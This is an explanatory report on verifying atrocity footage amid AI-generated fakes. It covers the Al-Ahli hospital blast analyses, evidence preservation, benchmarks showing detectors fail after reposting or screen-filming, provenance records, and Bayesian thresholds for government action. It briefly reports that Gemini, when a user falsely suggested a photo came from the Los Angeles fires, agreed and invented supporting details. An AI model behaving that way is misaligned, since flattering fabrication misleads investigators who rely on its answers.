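A genuine clip with one altered detail passes most of these checks, because the street is real, the shadows are right, other people filmed the same explosion, and the hospital did receive the wounded. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarises interviews by Columbia Journalism Review, reports that verification specialist Henk van Ess calls such images "hybrid AI" and gives the example of a changed badge on a soldier's uniform. Changing the badge could shift the blame for a massacre from one army to another.

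Experts can disagree about whether a clip has been edited. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video that appeared to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran. The strike did happen. Some fact-checkers and forensics experts judged the video genuine, partly because they could match the buildings and other footage. Specialists who analysed it with AI detection tools pointed to blurred patches and to people and motorcycles that reacted oddly to the blast. WITNESS staff, who reported the dispute, described the case as unsolved. They also noted that major newsrooms had validated an Israeli video of Israel's strike on Tehran's Evin Prison, which the staff consider fabricated footage of a real event.

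An edited image can also discredit the original footage, even if the editor only wanted a clearer picture. After federal agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, an AI-enhanced image based on real footage of the killing spread widely. WITNESS reports that people used it to cast doubt on the authentic videos.

The best defence is to check the detail on which the accusation depends, rather than the whole clip. If a badge identifies the killers, investigators need the unedited file or a second clip in which the badge is visible. Comparing sources also works for satellite images. Strick describes a Russian military facility near St Petersburg that appeared on Yandex Maps, a Russian service, as copied squares of fake forest. Images from other providers showed the buildings.

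When only one camera recorded a crucial detail, investigators may have nothing to compare it with. A skilled edit to that detail in real footage is probably harder to expose than a wholly generated massacre, and investigators who have verified the place and time may be more inclined to trust the footage.

### Recording and preserving the work

The Berkeley Protocol is non-binding guidance, but a court may ask investigators to show that they handled a file properly. For material to be used in court, OHCHR advises them to save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. They should also save the media file, any metadata, relevant comments and details about the uploader, and record who collected the material, when, and from which machine.

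After saving a file, investigators should record its hash value, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since they saved it. It does not show that the file was genuine when they saved it.

The rest of the process resembles the handling of physical evidence. Investigators keep an untouched original, work only on copies, and log everyone who has had custody of the file. OHCHR cites experts' advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in a different location. Investigators also need to save footage quickly, because platforms are especially likely to remove graphic footage, which may be the best evidence of a crime.

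Records of an investigator's work let someone else repeat it and find mistakes. Chatbot answers are poorly suited to this kind of checking. WITNESS staff showed Gemini a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv, which it identified correctly. When they then suggested that the photo came from the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and invented supporting details. An investigator who uses a model to find a location should therefore record the matching landmarks, which others can check, rather than the model's answer.

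### What practitioners reported in 2026

Investigators interviewed in 2026 said they were seeing more fakes and had less genuine material to compare them with. In March, early in the war with Iran, BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh said the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Browne expects verifying video, and especially audio, to become "extremely challenging".

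The loss of genuine footage may be the bigger problem, because comparing independent clips is one of the stronger checks. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told Columbia Journalism Review that the amount of footage from Iran and Gaza had fallen dramatically compared with Syria and Ukraine. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported internet blackouts in Iran, many arrests in Gulf states for filming damage, and wider military censorship in Israel.

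Planet Labs, a major commercial provider of satellite images, stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026, so analysts have fewer places to buy recent images to compare with suspicious ones. Later that year, Google briefly added a feature to Google Earth that could generate fake satellite views, but withdrew it after criticism.

Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian said verifying footage once needed little more than a laptop and a phone, but can now require expensive software. Browne worries about shrinking newsroom budgets, particularly outside the largest organisations.

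Technology can't replace most of this labour, but it can help one person do more. Van Ess estimated in Poynter (2026) that 60–70% of visual forensics is human work. Early in the Gaza war, Browne's team used an AI model to search satellite images of areas that Israel had designated as safe. It found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs, and a reporter then checked every one. These views come from people with an interest in funding for their own field, although the blackouts and the end of Planet's daily images are facts.

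### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion struck the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where many civilians were sheltering from Israeli strikes. Gaza's health ministry blamed Israel, while Israel's military blamed a misfired rocket from Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group. The New York Times, CNN and other newsrooms cited the ministry's claim in their first reports.

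The footage of the Gaza hospital blast was real, and it showed where and when the explosion happened. Bellingcat's *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023) gave coordinates for the likely crater the next day. The New York Times, the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal, CNN and the Associated Press all analysed the videos in depth but, according to NewsLab, did not all agree on who was responsible.

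Human Rights Watch (2023) published one of the most detailed analyses. Its researchers couldn't visit the site, so they relied on footage, satellite images, experts and five witnesses. A video filmed 160 metres away recorded the sound of a motor-driven munition, which was evidence against an artillery shell or an air-dropped bomb. The researchers used photographs to measure the crater at about 90 by 60 centimetres and at most 40 centimetres deep, far too small for a large bomb. The fragment marks lacked the uniform pattern left by some missiles that Israel often uses. The fireball and burned cars suggested that leftover rocket fuel had ignited, perhaps together with other fuel at the site.

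Investigators concluded that the explosion came from an apparent rocket of a type that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, but they reached no conclusion about who had launched it. Videos showed a barrage of Palestinian rockets leaving a site five kilometres away 43 seconds before the explosion. The rockets were visible only for the first few seconds of flight, so nobody could tell from the footage whether one had passed over the hospital.

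*Israeli Disinformation*, by the London research agency Forensic Architecture, disputed Israel's account that a failed rocket caused the al-Ahli hospital blast. An Israeli spokesman had shown journalists an image of an explosion in the sky and said it showed the rocket failing. Forensic Architecture used footage from Gaza City and Tel Aviv to reconstruct the path of the object that exploded, and found that it was probably an Israeli interceptor 5.7 kilometres from the hospital. The hospital blast came eight seconds later. Debris would have had to average over 700 metres a second to reach the hospital in that time, while debris falling freely from that height would have taken about half a minute to land. Human Rights Watch also ruled out the interceptor as the cause, and Middle East Eye's *Human Rights Watch calls for impartial investigation into al-Ahli hospital blast* reports that the New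 York Times had reached a similar finding in October.

The two analyses conflict over rocket fuel. Forensic Architecture tracked 17 rockets in the barrage and found that all had stopped burning about four kilometres west of the hospital. If they had no fuel left, none of them could have caused the fire in the way Human Rights Watch proposed. That conclusion depends on the cameras having captured every rocket, and on an anonymous expert's view that a rocket motor is very unlikely to go out with fuel remaining. Forensic Architecture called the cause inconclusive and did not identify another weapon that would fit the crater.

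Britain's Channel 4 found that the damage at Al-Ahli Hospital didn't look like the result of an airstrike that detonates on the ground, but it did not rule out a munition that explodes in the air, according to JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023). Israel had released a recording that it said was a phone call between Hamas members about a misfire. Two Arabic-speaking journalists told Channel 4 that the language sounded fake.

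The most probable cause is a Palestinian rocket, though this is unproven, and a large Israeli bomb is very unlikely. Fragments could have settled the matter, and a witness told Human Rights Watch that Gaza's interior ministry had collected all the shrapnel. One Hamas official promised to show it to the world, and another claimed that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Human Rights Watch pointed out that substantial parts of a munition usually survive. Hamas had a strong motive to publish pieces of an Israeli weapon, so its failure to do so is some evidence against its account, although it said that the fighting had slowed its investigation.

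The number of deaths also remained uncertain. The health ministry reported 471, the director of the hospital that received the victims put the toll closer to 250, and a US intelligence report put it at the low end of 100 to 300, according to VOA.

### How long verification takes

Investigators can sometimes expose a crude fake within hours. A fabricated video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, calling for surrender appeared on 16 March 2022 and was exposed the same day (Lippold 2026, *Seeing What Is Already There, Chapter 3*). That was an easy case because Zelensky could deny it himself, which the supposed victims of an invented massacre in a closed region can't do.

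Finding the likely crater at Al-Ahli took a day. Two days after the explosion, Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, thought it looked like a failed rocket but stressed that it was still early, according to RUSI's *What video, pictures and other evidence tell us about Al-Ahli hospital blast* (2023). On 23 October, The New York Times published an editors' note about its first reports. Human Rights Watch published its findings 40 days after the explosion and still called for further investigation.

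Naming a perpetrator can take months even with plenty of evidence. After Russian forces left the Ukrainian town of Bucha in March 2022, Browne's team tried to identify the unit that had killed civilians there. Browne said that "within months", which he regarded as fast, they had gathered evidence that a war crimes tribunal might be able to use. CNN's Nima Elbagir estimated that a team could perhaps complete one very large investigation every two months, according to the Royal Television Society's *Open-source material is transforming the world of investigative journalism*.

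Governments seldom wait for open-source investigators to finish. The White House took only nine days to assess the Damascus attack, but it had intelligence that those investigators lack. A government without such intelligence may know within a day or two where and when a killing happened, but have to choose its response weeks before anyone can show who was responsible.

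## Detection software and provenance records

Officials with a day or two to judge a clip will be tempted by AI detectors, which take seconds to estimate, from the file alone, whether AI generated or altered an image or video. Provenance records are signed data attached to a file that show how, when and with what device or tool someone made or edited it. They let honest people document their footage before anyone questions it.

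### How detectors work

Developers train a detector on large sets of real and AI-generated files until it can score new ones. The user then picks a threshold, and any file that scores above it counts as fake. With a higher threshold, the detector labels fewer real files as fake but misses more fakes.

The earliest detectors looked for regular patterns that generators leave when they enlarge a small image to full size, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Some later detectors use a diffusion model, a generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise. The detector has the model rebuild the image and measures how much the result has changed. The amount of change tends to differ between AI images and photographs. Other detectors add a small classifier to a general-purpose vision model already trained on a huge number of web images. Video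 detectors can also check whether motion or appearance changes implausibly between frames. Anyone can also ask a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts images, whether a file is real.

Detectors sometimes rely on features that have nothing to do with whether a video is fake. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested a video detector called Skyra. One version caught 34% of a generator's fakes when the clips varied in length, but 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the large advantage on clips ending at exactly five seconds almost vanished. Skyra had probably learned from its training data to associate that length with fakes, so a forger could evade it by trimming the video.

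### Why compression, reposting and filming a screen weaken detectors

Social media platforms compress videos, which removes fine detail that viewers would hardly notice, including many traces of AI generation. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares a real frame with an AI-generated version of it. The generated frame had faint, scattered edges across smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After 20 rounds of simulated reposting, those edges were gone, and both frames had the same marks of compression.

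Filming a screen is usually more damaging, because the camera records light from the screen rather than the original pixels. It also adds marks such as wavy interference patterns, softened edges and uneven lighting, as *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes. People often do this innocently, for example when they film a television report or a clip playing on a friend's phone, but a forger can do it deliberately.

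Software can often detect that someone has filmed a screen. The software in *Mitigating S-RAHA* was 98.89% accurate on its test images, although high-quality copies from modern OLED screens remain difficult to detect. Detecting the filming doesn't establish whether the picture on the screen was real.

Some detectors make the opposite error, mistaking the flaws of ordinary phone footage for signs of AI. Phone cameras refocus repeatedly, skew fast-moving objects and produce grainy pictures in the dark. In Liu and colleagues' test, such effects raised the false-positive rate of D3, one of the better detectors, by 39 percentage points. A resident filming shelling at night could easily produce several of these flaws in one clip.

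### The RRDataset study

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test on still images. Its RRDataset contains 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images in seven categories: war and conflict, disasters, political events, public health, religion and culture, work, and everyday life. In every category except everyday life, the real images came from sources including news agencies, the UN and the Red Cross.

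The researchers made two further versions of every image. They made one by sending the image through platforms such as Telegram, WhatsApp, Facebook and X between two and six times, and the other by re-digitising it, either by scanning or photographing a printout or by photographing a screen or projection. They then tested 17 detectors, after fine-tuning nearly all of them on part of the dataset, and 10 vision-language models without special training.

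DRCT-ConvB, which is trained on images that a diffusion model has redrawn, was the best detector, with 89.59% accuracy across original, shared and re-digitised images. It detected 93.52% of the AI images in their original form and 92.82% after sharing, but only 64.34% after re-digitisation. Its accuracy on real images was 95.52% for originals and 96.22% after re-digitisation, so almost all the added errors were AI images classified as real.

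| Share of AI images identified | Original | After sharing | After re-digitising |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o (vision-language model) | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% |
| People, high-stakes images, first round | 46.2% | 23.3% | 29.2% |

SAFE was the best of these at detecting fakes in their original files but nearly useless once someone had shared them. DIRE survived sharing but not re-digitisation. An agency that tested either detector only on original files would have badly misjudged it. GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 84.09% beat 16 of the 17 specialised detectors, but it correctly identified only 76.92% of real images after re-digitisation, down from 92.68% of the originals.

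These scores pool all seven categories, so they don't show how well any detector handles war images. The human results are more specific because the researchers randomly assigned 192 people to judge either everyday images or images from the six high-stakes categories, including war. Participants worked on 4K screens with no time limit and no internet access.

In the first round, people who saw high-stakes images were right 54.52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 65.09% for everyday images. They were better at recognising real high-stakes images than fake ones, accepting 84% of the originals but only 65% after re-digitisation. After everyone studied a few examples, accuracy on high-stakes images rose to 64.52% in a second test. Over both rounds, people identified 39.64% of high-stakes fakes, against 58.29% of everyday ones. Some training evidently helps, but the second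 test came straight after the examples, so it didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

In the high-stakes group, 89.31% said that they lean towards calling an image AI-generated when they can't decide, but the group accepted most of the fakes as real. People may therefore be less suspicious than they think.

### Results from 2026

The newest generators in RRDataset date from 2024, and both generators and detectors have improved since. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, ran newer detectors on the same images. One of the strongest, a simple classifier attached to the general-purpose vision model DINOv3, was not fine-tuned on RRDataset. It caught 93.0% of the original fakes, 71.2% after sharing and 64.7% after re-digitisation, so progress in general vision models has not removed the weakness on shared and re-digitised images. The same detector was right only about 45%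 to 61% of the time on images in which AI had altered one area, so it would be little help in detecting a changed badge on a soldier's uniform.

Detectors do worse on video. Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors in November 2026 on 10,000 clips, including wartime footage, after up to 20 rounds of simulated reposting. With each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

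WaveRep, the best detector, caught 14.1% of fake videos after reposting. Before reposting it had performed well, with an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is no better than chance. WaveRep's AUC fell almost to 0.5 within five re-encodings. D3's AUC hardly changed with reposting but never exceeded about 0.7, and at its normal setting D3 wrongly flagged 44% of real videos.

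Some detectors that reason about a video's content did especially badly on war, crime, disasters and security-camera footage. One, Ivy-xDetector, caught about a third as many fakes there as among other videos. Liu and colleagues attribute this to poor picture quality, chaotic movement and plausible stories, which are all normal in real footage of such events. They also showed 22 clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists. Together, the two groups did no better than they would have by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students, though 13 people and 22 clips are too few for firm conclusions.

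In August, Liang and colleagues reached similar conclusions using fakes made as a propagandist might make them. They gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real crisis clips and used them to generate the footage that followed. Seven standard detectors that had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 in earlier tests averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on these clips, depending on the generator.

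Five set-ups of more specialised detectors caught 46.0% of the fakes at first. After Liang and colleagues re-encoded the clips, halved their resolution, cut them to eight frames a second and added a false news badge, the detectors caught 1.4%. Adding the badge to clips that had already been re-encoded cut the share caught from 29.9% to 14.0%, although the scene was the same.

Twenty human reviewers did better than most of the software, recognising 60.3% of the generated clips, but only 40.7% of those made by Seedance 2.0, one of the newest generators. They also called real crisis clips AI-generated in 22.8% of their judgements.

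Some laboratory results are much better. The detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) still scored about 97 out of 100 after one ordinary re-encoding. The test covered four generators, including Google's older Veo 2. A single re-encoding also degrades a video much less than a chain of reposts does. Such a detector could plausibly help an analyst who has the original file, but there is little reason to trust it on a clip that has been through several messaging apps.

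### What it means when a detector passes a clip

The value of a "real" verdict depends on how many of the clips in circulation are fake. Let r be the share of clips that are real and f the share that are fake. If a detector passes a share s of real clips and misses a share m of fakes, then

P(real | passed) = (r × s) / (r × s + f × m)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 circulating clips are fake, and that DRCT-ConvB performs on them as it did on still images:

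- With original files, it passes 100 × 0.9552 = 95.5 real clips and 900 × 0.0648 = 58.3 fakes. A clip that passes is real with probability 95.5 / (95.5 + 58.3), or about 62%.
- After re-digitisation, it passes 100 × 0.9622 = 96.2 real clips and 900 × 0.3566 = 320.9 fakes. The probability is now 96.2 / (96.2 + 320.9), or about 23%.

An official who reads that this detector is 90% accurate might treat a pass as near proof that a clip is real, even though the clip is more likely to be fake. WaveRep does worse on reposted video. Given 100 real clips and 900 fakes, at the 1% false-alarm setting it would pass 99 of the real clips and about 773 of the fakes. A clip that passed would have about an 11% chance of being real, compared with 10% before the test.

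Analysts can rely on a flag more when fakes are common and on a pass more when they are rare. If analysts had the original files of 1,000 clips and 90% were fake, DRCT-ConvB would flag about 842 fakes and only four or five real clips, so a flagged clip would almost certainly be fake. If only 10% were fake, it would flag about 94 fakes and 40 real clips, and three in ten flags would be wrong.

Nobody knows the real share, and 90% is a deliberately severe assumption. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that AFP had published more than 500 debunks during the Iran war by April 2026, and that AFP found only a fifth to a quarter of them involved AI. Debunks aren't a random sample of footage, but even a perfect AI detector would have missed most of the falsehoods AFP exposed.

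### The "hands in the ground" video from Sudan

In June 2026 a video spread on X and Facebook that appeared to show rows of people buried alive in Sudan, with only their hands above the soil. One post on X had 8.4 million views. Soch Fact Check (2026), a Pakistani fact-checking organisation, ran the clip through several detectors:

| Detector | Score for AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation | 45.1% | Probably not AI |
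| NVIDIA Synthetic Video Detector | 31.5% | Synthetic |
| TruthScan | 67% | AI-generated |
| DetectVideo AI | 47% | No strong signs of AI |
| UncovAI | 95% | AI-generated |

NVIDIA's threshold was 30%, so its verdict was "synthetic", while Hive's verdict was the opposite despite a higher score. Officials can't interpret these percentages without knowing each tool's threshold.

Different copies also produced different results. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video Of Hands Sticking Out Of The Ground*, uploaded a copy from X to Hive and got a score of 81.6%. Soch Fact Check got 100% for a version from February. Reposting may have worn away the traces, which would explain the difference, though nobody tested this directly. Soch Fact Check also used a Northwestern University service that combines many models with human analysts. The analysts saw hands blurring into one another but thought poor video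 quality could explain it.

Thompson settled the question by searching for earlier copies of the clip. Someone had posted a clearer one on 26 February, with the caption "Real or AI?", in "Crazed AI", a Facebook group whose rules allow only AI-generated images and videos. Many of the hands had too many or too few fingers, and neither the caption nor the soundtrack mentioned Sudan. Brazilian fact-checkers had already debunked the clip in early March, when posts described the victims as persecuted Christians in Sudan or Mozambique. The search worked only because the fake was four months old when it went viral.

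Real mass graves do exist in Sudan, as Soch Fact Check stressed, so an analyst who lowered the estimated risk to Sudanese civilians after rejecting the video would also have been mistaken.

### The Netanyahu café video

On 12 March 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appeared in a video about the ongoing war with Iran. A blurry still from it seemed to show a sixth finger on his hand, and people on social media concluded that he was dead and that Israel had used AI to hide it. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, the apparent finger was the bulge of his palm.

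A few days later Netanyahu posted a video from a café, holding up both hands. The video was genuine, but one detection tool scored it "96.9 percent AI-generated", and conspiracy theorists cited the score as proof that it was fake. Chopra reports that other tools reached the opposite conclusion. Grok, the chatbot on X, also called the video a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*.

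Checks outside the file again provided the better evidence. PolitiFact (2026) matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the same café from September 2025, and the café had posted its own pictures of the visit. GetReal Security, a forensics company, found no sign of AI in the video's sound or images.

Detectors were of some use in this episode. The University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video* describes a tool that gave a high probability that a different video, which showed Netanyahu's death, was synthetic. That clip also contained visible mistakes. But anyone can run a genuine video through many tools and publish only the score that makes it look most fake. Someone who wanted to discredit a real atrocity image could do the same, and few victims could rebut the claim in person, as Netanyahu did by returning to a café.

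Detectors are most useful for choosing which clips to examine first. Analysts should run them on the earliest and cleanest copy of each clip and keep every result with its threshold, including results that conflict.

### How provenance records work

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records are also known as Content Credentials. Making one involves several steps:

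1. The camera or app calculates a hash of the picture or video.
2. It lists statements about the file, such as the time, the device, the software and any edits.
3. It signs the hash and the statements with a private cryptographic key.
4. It attaches the signature and a certificate that identifies the issuer.

Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the picture or the signed statements, the check fails. A participating editing program can add a signed entry for each change, which gives the file a history.

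People who document abuses can use secure capture apps to create provenance records. ProofMode, a free app from the Guardian Project, signs a hash of each photo or video along with details such as the time, place and device. eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app from the International Bar Association, also sends the footage to secure storage so the organisation can later show that nobody has altered it.

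The signature on a provenance record protects its statements from tampering but can't make them true. Jia and colleagues point out that a signed history may omit unrecorded events and can't establish that the scene is real. A camera will produce a valid record of actors posing as corpses, or of an AI-generated massacre playing on a monitor, though software that spots filmed screens may detect the monitor. The record's reliability also depends on the issuer, so an army's signature on its own video shows only that the army issued it.

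### Where the record disappears

Provenance records are easily lost. Taking a screenshot creates a new image without the old record, and converting a video to another format can remove the video's record, as Jia and colleagues note. Many social media platforms and messaging apps re-encode uploads, so a clip can lose its record the first time someone forwards it. Footage from a war zone has often been forwarded several times before it reaches analysts.

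One remedy is an invisible watermark, a faint signal in the picture that can survive long enough to lead a checker to a full record stored elsewhere. Some AI companies also use watermarks to label what their generators produce. But in a test that Jia and colleagues cite, one of the strongest watermarks, VINE-R, survived in 99.8% of images after an AI model regenerated them and in only 36.3% after a model turned them into video. A forger who starts from a still photograph makes the same conversion to video. Forgers can also use a generator that adds no watermark.

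### The risk to people who film

The details that make a provenance record convincing can also identify the person who filmed the clip. An exact time and location may show that a particular resident filmed from a particular window. If the same key signs every clip, anyone who identifies the key's owner can connect that person to all of them. Soldiers who search a phone at a checkpoint may recognise a capture app or find the files.

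Jia and colleagues argue that provenance systems should reveal only what a claim requires. A human rights group could keep the full record, publish a copy without the location, and vouch for the source without naming them. This protects the witness, but outsiders have to trust the group. Some people will reasonably decide not to record these details.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

Genuine footage can lack a provenance record because the phone never made one, a platform removed it, or the owner deleted it for safety. Fakes lack one too. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 clips are real, and that one of those 100 arrives with its record intact while no fake does. Then 99 of the 999 clips without a record are real, so a missing record lowers the probability that a clip is real only from 10% to 9.9%.

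If 90 of the 100 real clips arrived with intact records, only ten of the 910 unsigned clips, about 1%, would be real, and a missing record would be useful evidence that a clip was fake. Images from satellite companies or major news agencies might one day carry intact records that often. This is very unlikely for phone video from a besieged city, and a government that demanded signed footage from there would mostly be ignoring people with old phones, bad connections and good reasons to hide who they are.

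## How much footage should count in an intelligence assessment

An investigator checks whether a massacre video is genuine, but the official who reads the report has to judge how likely it is that a mass atrocity is happening, and whether that is likely enough to justify acting. A clip of uncertain origin can raise that probability, though often by less than its impact on viewers suggests.

Evidence seldom proves a case on its own. It usually makes one explanation somewhat more or less probable, as Zlotnick wrote in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal. Bayes' theorem, a standard result in probability, gives the size of the change.

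### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Analysts multiply it by the odds they held before:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

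Suppose analysts estimate from earlier reports that there is a 20% probability that soldiers are carrying out a mass atrocity in a town. Then a video appears that seems to show the soldiers shooting civilians. A clip like this has a 90% chance of surfacing if the atrocity is real and a 1% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 22.5 and the probability to about 96%.

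Now suppose that easier fabrication has raised the chance of such a clip appearing without an atrocity from 1% to 30%. The likelihood ratio falls to 3, and the clip raises the odds of an atrocity only to 0.75, a probability of 43%. At 1%, the same clip made an atrocity nearly certain.

The 30% is the chance that a convincing clip surfaces when there is no atrocity, called the false-clip rate below. It differs from the share of circulating clips that are fake, which mattered for judging how far to trust a detector's verdict. Most clips from a war could be fake even if a convincing fake about this particular town was unlikely.

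Verification helps because fakes fail checks more often than real clips do. Suppose the initial probability of an atrocity is 20%, with a 90% chance that a real clip appears if it happened and a 30% chance that a fake appears if it didn't. If investigators' checks pass 80% of real clips and 10% of fakes, the likelihood ratio for a clip that passes is (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.1), or 24, and the probability of an atrocity rises to 86%. For a clip that fails, the ratio is about 0.67, and the probability drops to 14%. It stays above zero because a real clip can fail the checks and a fake clip can appear even when the atrocity is real.

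During a network blackout, both the presence and the absence of footage are weaker evidence. Suppose that only 20% of real atrocities in a cut-off region would produce genuine footage, while forgers abroad still post fakes 30% of the time, whether or not an atrocity is happening. The chance of seeing at least one clip is then 44% if there is an atrocity and 30% if there isn't. A clip raises the probability of an atrocity from 20% to only 27%, and the absence of any clip lowers it to 17%. Officials watching such a region need other kinds of evidence.

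### Several clips of the same event

Three clips from independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) and raise the probability from 20% to 87%. If one person supplied all three, they are worth about as much as a single clip, which raises the probability to only 43%.

Analysts often can't tell whether matching clips come from independent sources or from one organised group, because a competent propagandist would post them from unrelated accounts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a group would release a set of matching clips when there was no atrocity. The set can then be at most 10 times as likely to appear with an atrocity as without one (1 / 0.10), however many clips it contains, since a group that can make three can also make a hundred. If analysts put the probability of an atrocity at 20% before seeing the footage, the footage alone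 could never raise it above 71%. One piece of evidence that the group couldn't have made would help analysts more than another fifty clips.

Some philosophers doubt that the rate of false clips has risen enough to matter. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may make false positives more likely but argues that the threat might still be negligible. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes are much less worrying given the social norms around recordings and the long history of doctored photographs.

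Those norms matter because people rarely judge a recording by its content alone. If a known journalist vouches for a clip, the relevant rate is how often that journalist passes on a fake, which may still be close to 1%. This is a good reason not to apply the 30% rate to every clip. It is less reassuring for clips from a besieged city, where analysts often don't know who filmed them.

### The threshold for action

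The threshold for action is the probability of atrocity above which a government judges acting better than not acting. Let F be the cost of acting when there is no atrocity, and M the cost of failing to act when there is one. If the probability of atrocity is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

M covers only the harm that acting would have prevented. If an intervention has a one in ten chance of stopping the killing, M is a tenth of what it would be if the intervention were certain to work. With F equal to the full harm, the threshold rises from 50% to 91%. Doubts about whether a bombing campaign would help therefore raise the standard of evidence for it, even if nobody doubts the footage.

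The table applies the formula to four invented cases. The last column shows how low the false-clip rate must be for a single unverified clip to justify acting, starting from 20%.

| Cost of acting wrongly compared with failing to act (F : M) | Threshold | One clip is enough if the false-clip rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 (perhaps a conditional statement) | 10% | No clip needed |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 22.5% |
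| 3 : 1 | 75% | 7.5% |
| 9 : 1 (perhaps air strikes) | 90% | 2.5% |

Analysts can advise a government whose threshold is 75% without knowing whether the false-clip rate is 10% or 30%, because one clip isn't enough to meet that threshold at either rate.

### How misplaced doubt and misplaced trust change decisions

A government acts on the false-clip rate it assumes, which may be wrong. Suppose two governments each act only when they put the probability of atrocity at 75% or higher. The first assumes a false-clip rate of 30% when the true rate is 1%. It puts the probability of atrocity at 43% when the correct figure is 96%, so it does nothing, which is decision paralysis. The second still assumes 1%, the rate from a few years ago, when the true rate has risen to 30%. It puts the probability at 96% when the correct figure is 43%, so it acts on a clip that a forger could easily have made. If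 the clip is fake, the government has been manipulated.

Neither mistake changes the decision of a government whose threshold for acting is below 43% or above 96%. A government with a threshold of 30% would act under either assumption, and one with a threshold of 98% would want more than a single clip under either.

Within that range, cautious governments are the most easily paralyzed. If the assumed rate of fakes rises from 1% to 3%, the probability falls from 96% to 88%, which is enough to stop a government with a 90% threshold from acting. A government with a 50% threshold would keep acting until the assumed rate passed 22.5%. Manipulation mainly threatens governments that underestimate the real rate of fakes, and a lower threshold makes them easier to deceive.

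A government can also fail to act on a real atrocity without misjudging the evidence. If the true rate is 30% and officials know it, they are right to put the probability at 43%, which is too low for them to intervene. Telling them to trust footage more would only make them easier to manipulate. They need another kind of evidence, or a more limited response that a lower probability would justify.

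### The cost of waiting

Waiting usually improves the evidence, but people whom earlier action could have saved may die in the meantime. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, most of them within about a week.

Suppose F and M are equal, so the threshold is 50%. One unverified clip has raised the probability to 43%. Investigators need a week to check the clip, and if it passes, the probability will rise to 86%.

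- If half of the preventable killing happens during that week, M halves and the threshold rises to 67%. The government should still act on a verified clip, although it will save far fewer people.
- If 90% of it happens during that week, the threshold rises to 91%. Even a verified clip is no longer enough, so the week of checking can't change the decision.

In the 90% case, the government must either act immediately at 43% or not act at all. Under its own threshold it shouldn't act at 43%, so the killing would continue to the end while the government followed its rule.

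Faster checks would help, and so would steps that do little harm if the report turns out to be false, such as moving peacekeepers closer or putting aircraft on alert. A government can take these steps at a probability of 43% and decide on anything larger once the checks are done.

Waiting can also weaken the evidence. After the chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee advised the prime minister that samples would not become useless by any fixed date. But it warned in *Syria* (2013) that the longer inspectors took to reach the sites, the harder it would be to establish the chain of evidence.

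### All-source analysis and confidence levels

All-source analysis means judging a question using every relevant kind of information together, mainly human sources, intercepted communications (signals intelligence), satellite and other imagery (geospatial intelligence), and open sources such as news and social media. It protects against fabricated footage mainly because a forger who controls one kind of evidence seldom controls the others. This protection fails if the sources are secretly connected, as when an informant is repeating what he saw in the video.

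The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires US analysts to describe anything that affects a source's credibility, including possible deception, and to assess plausible alternative explanations. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

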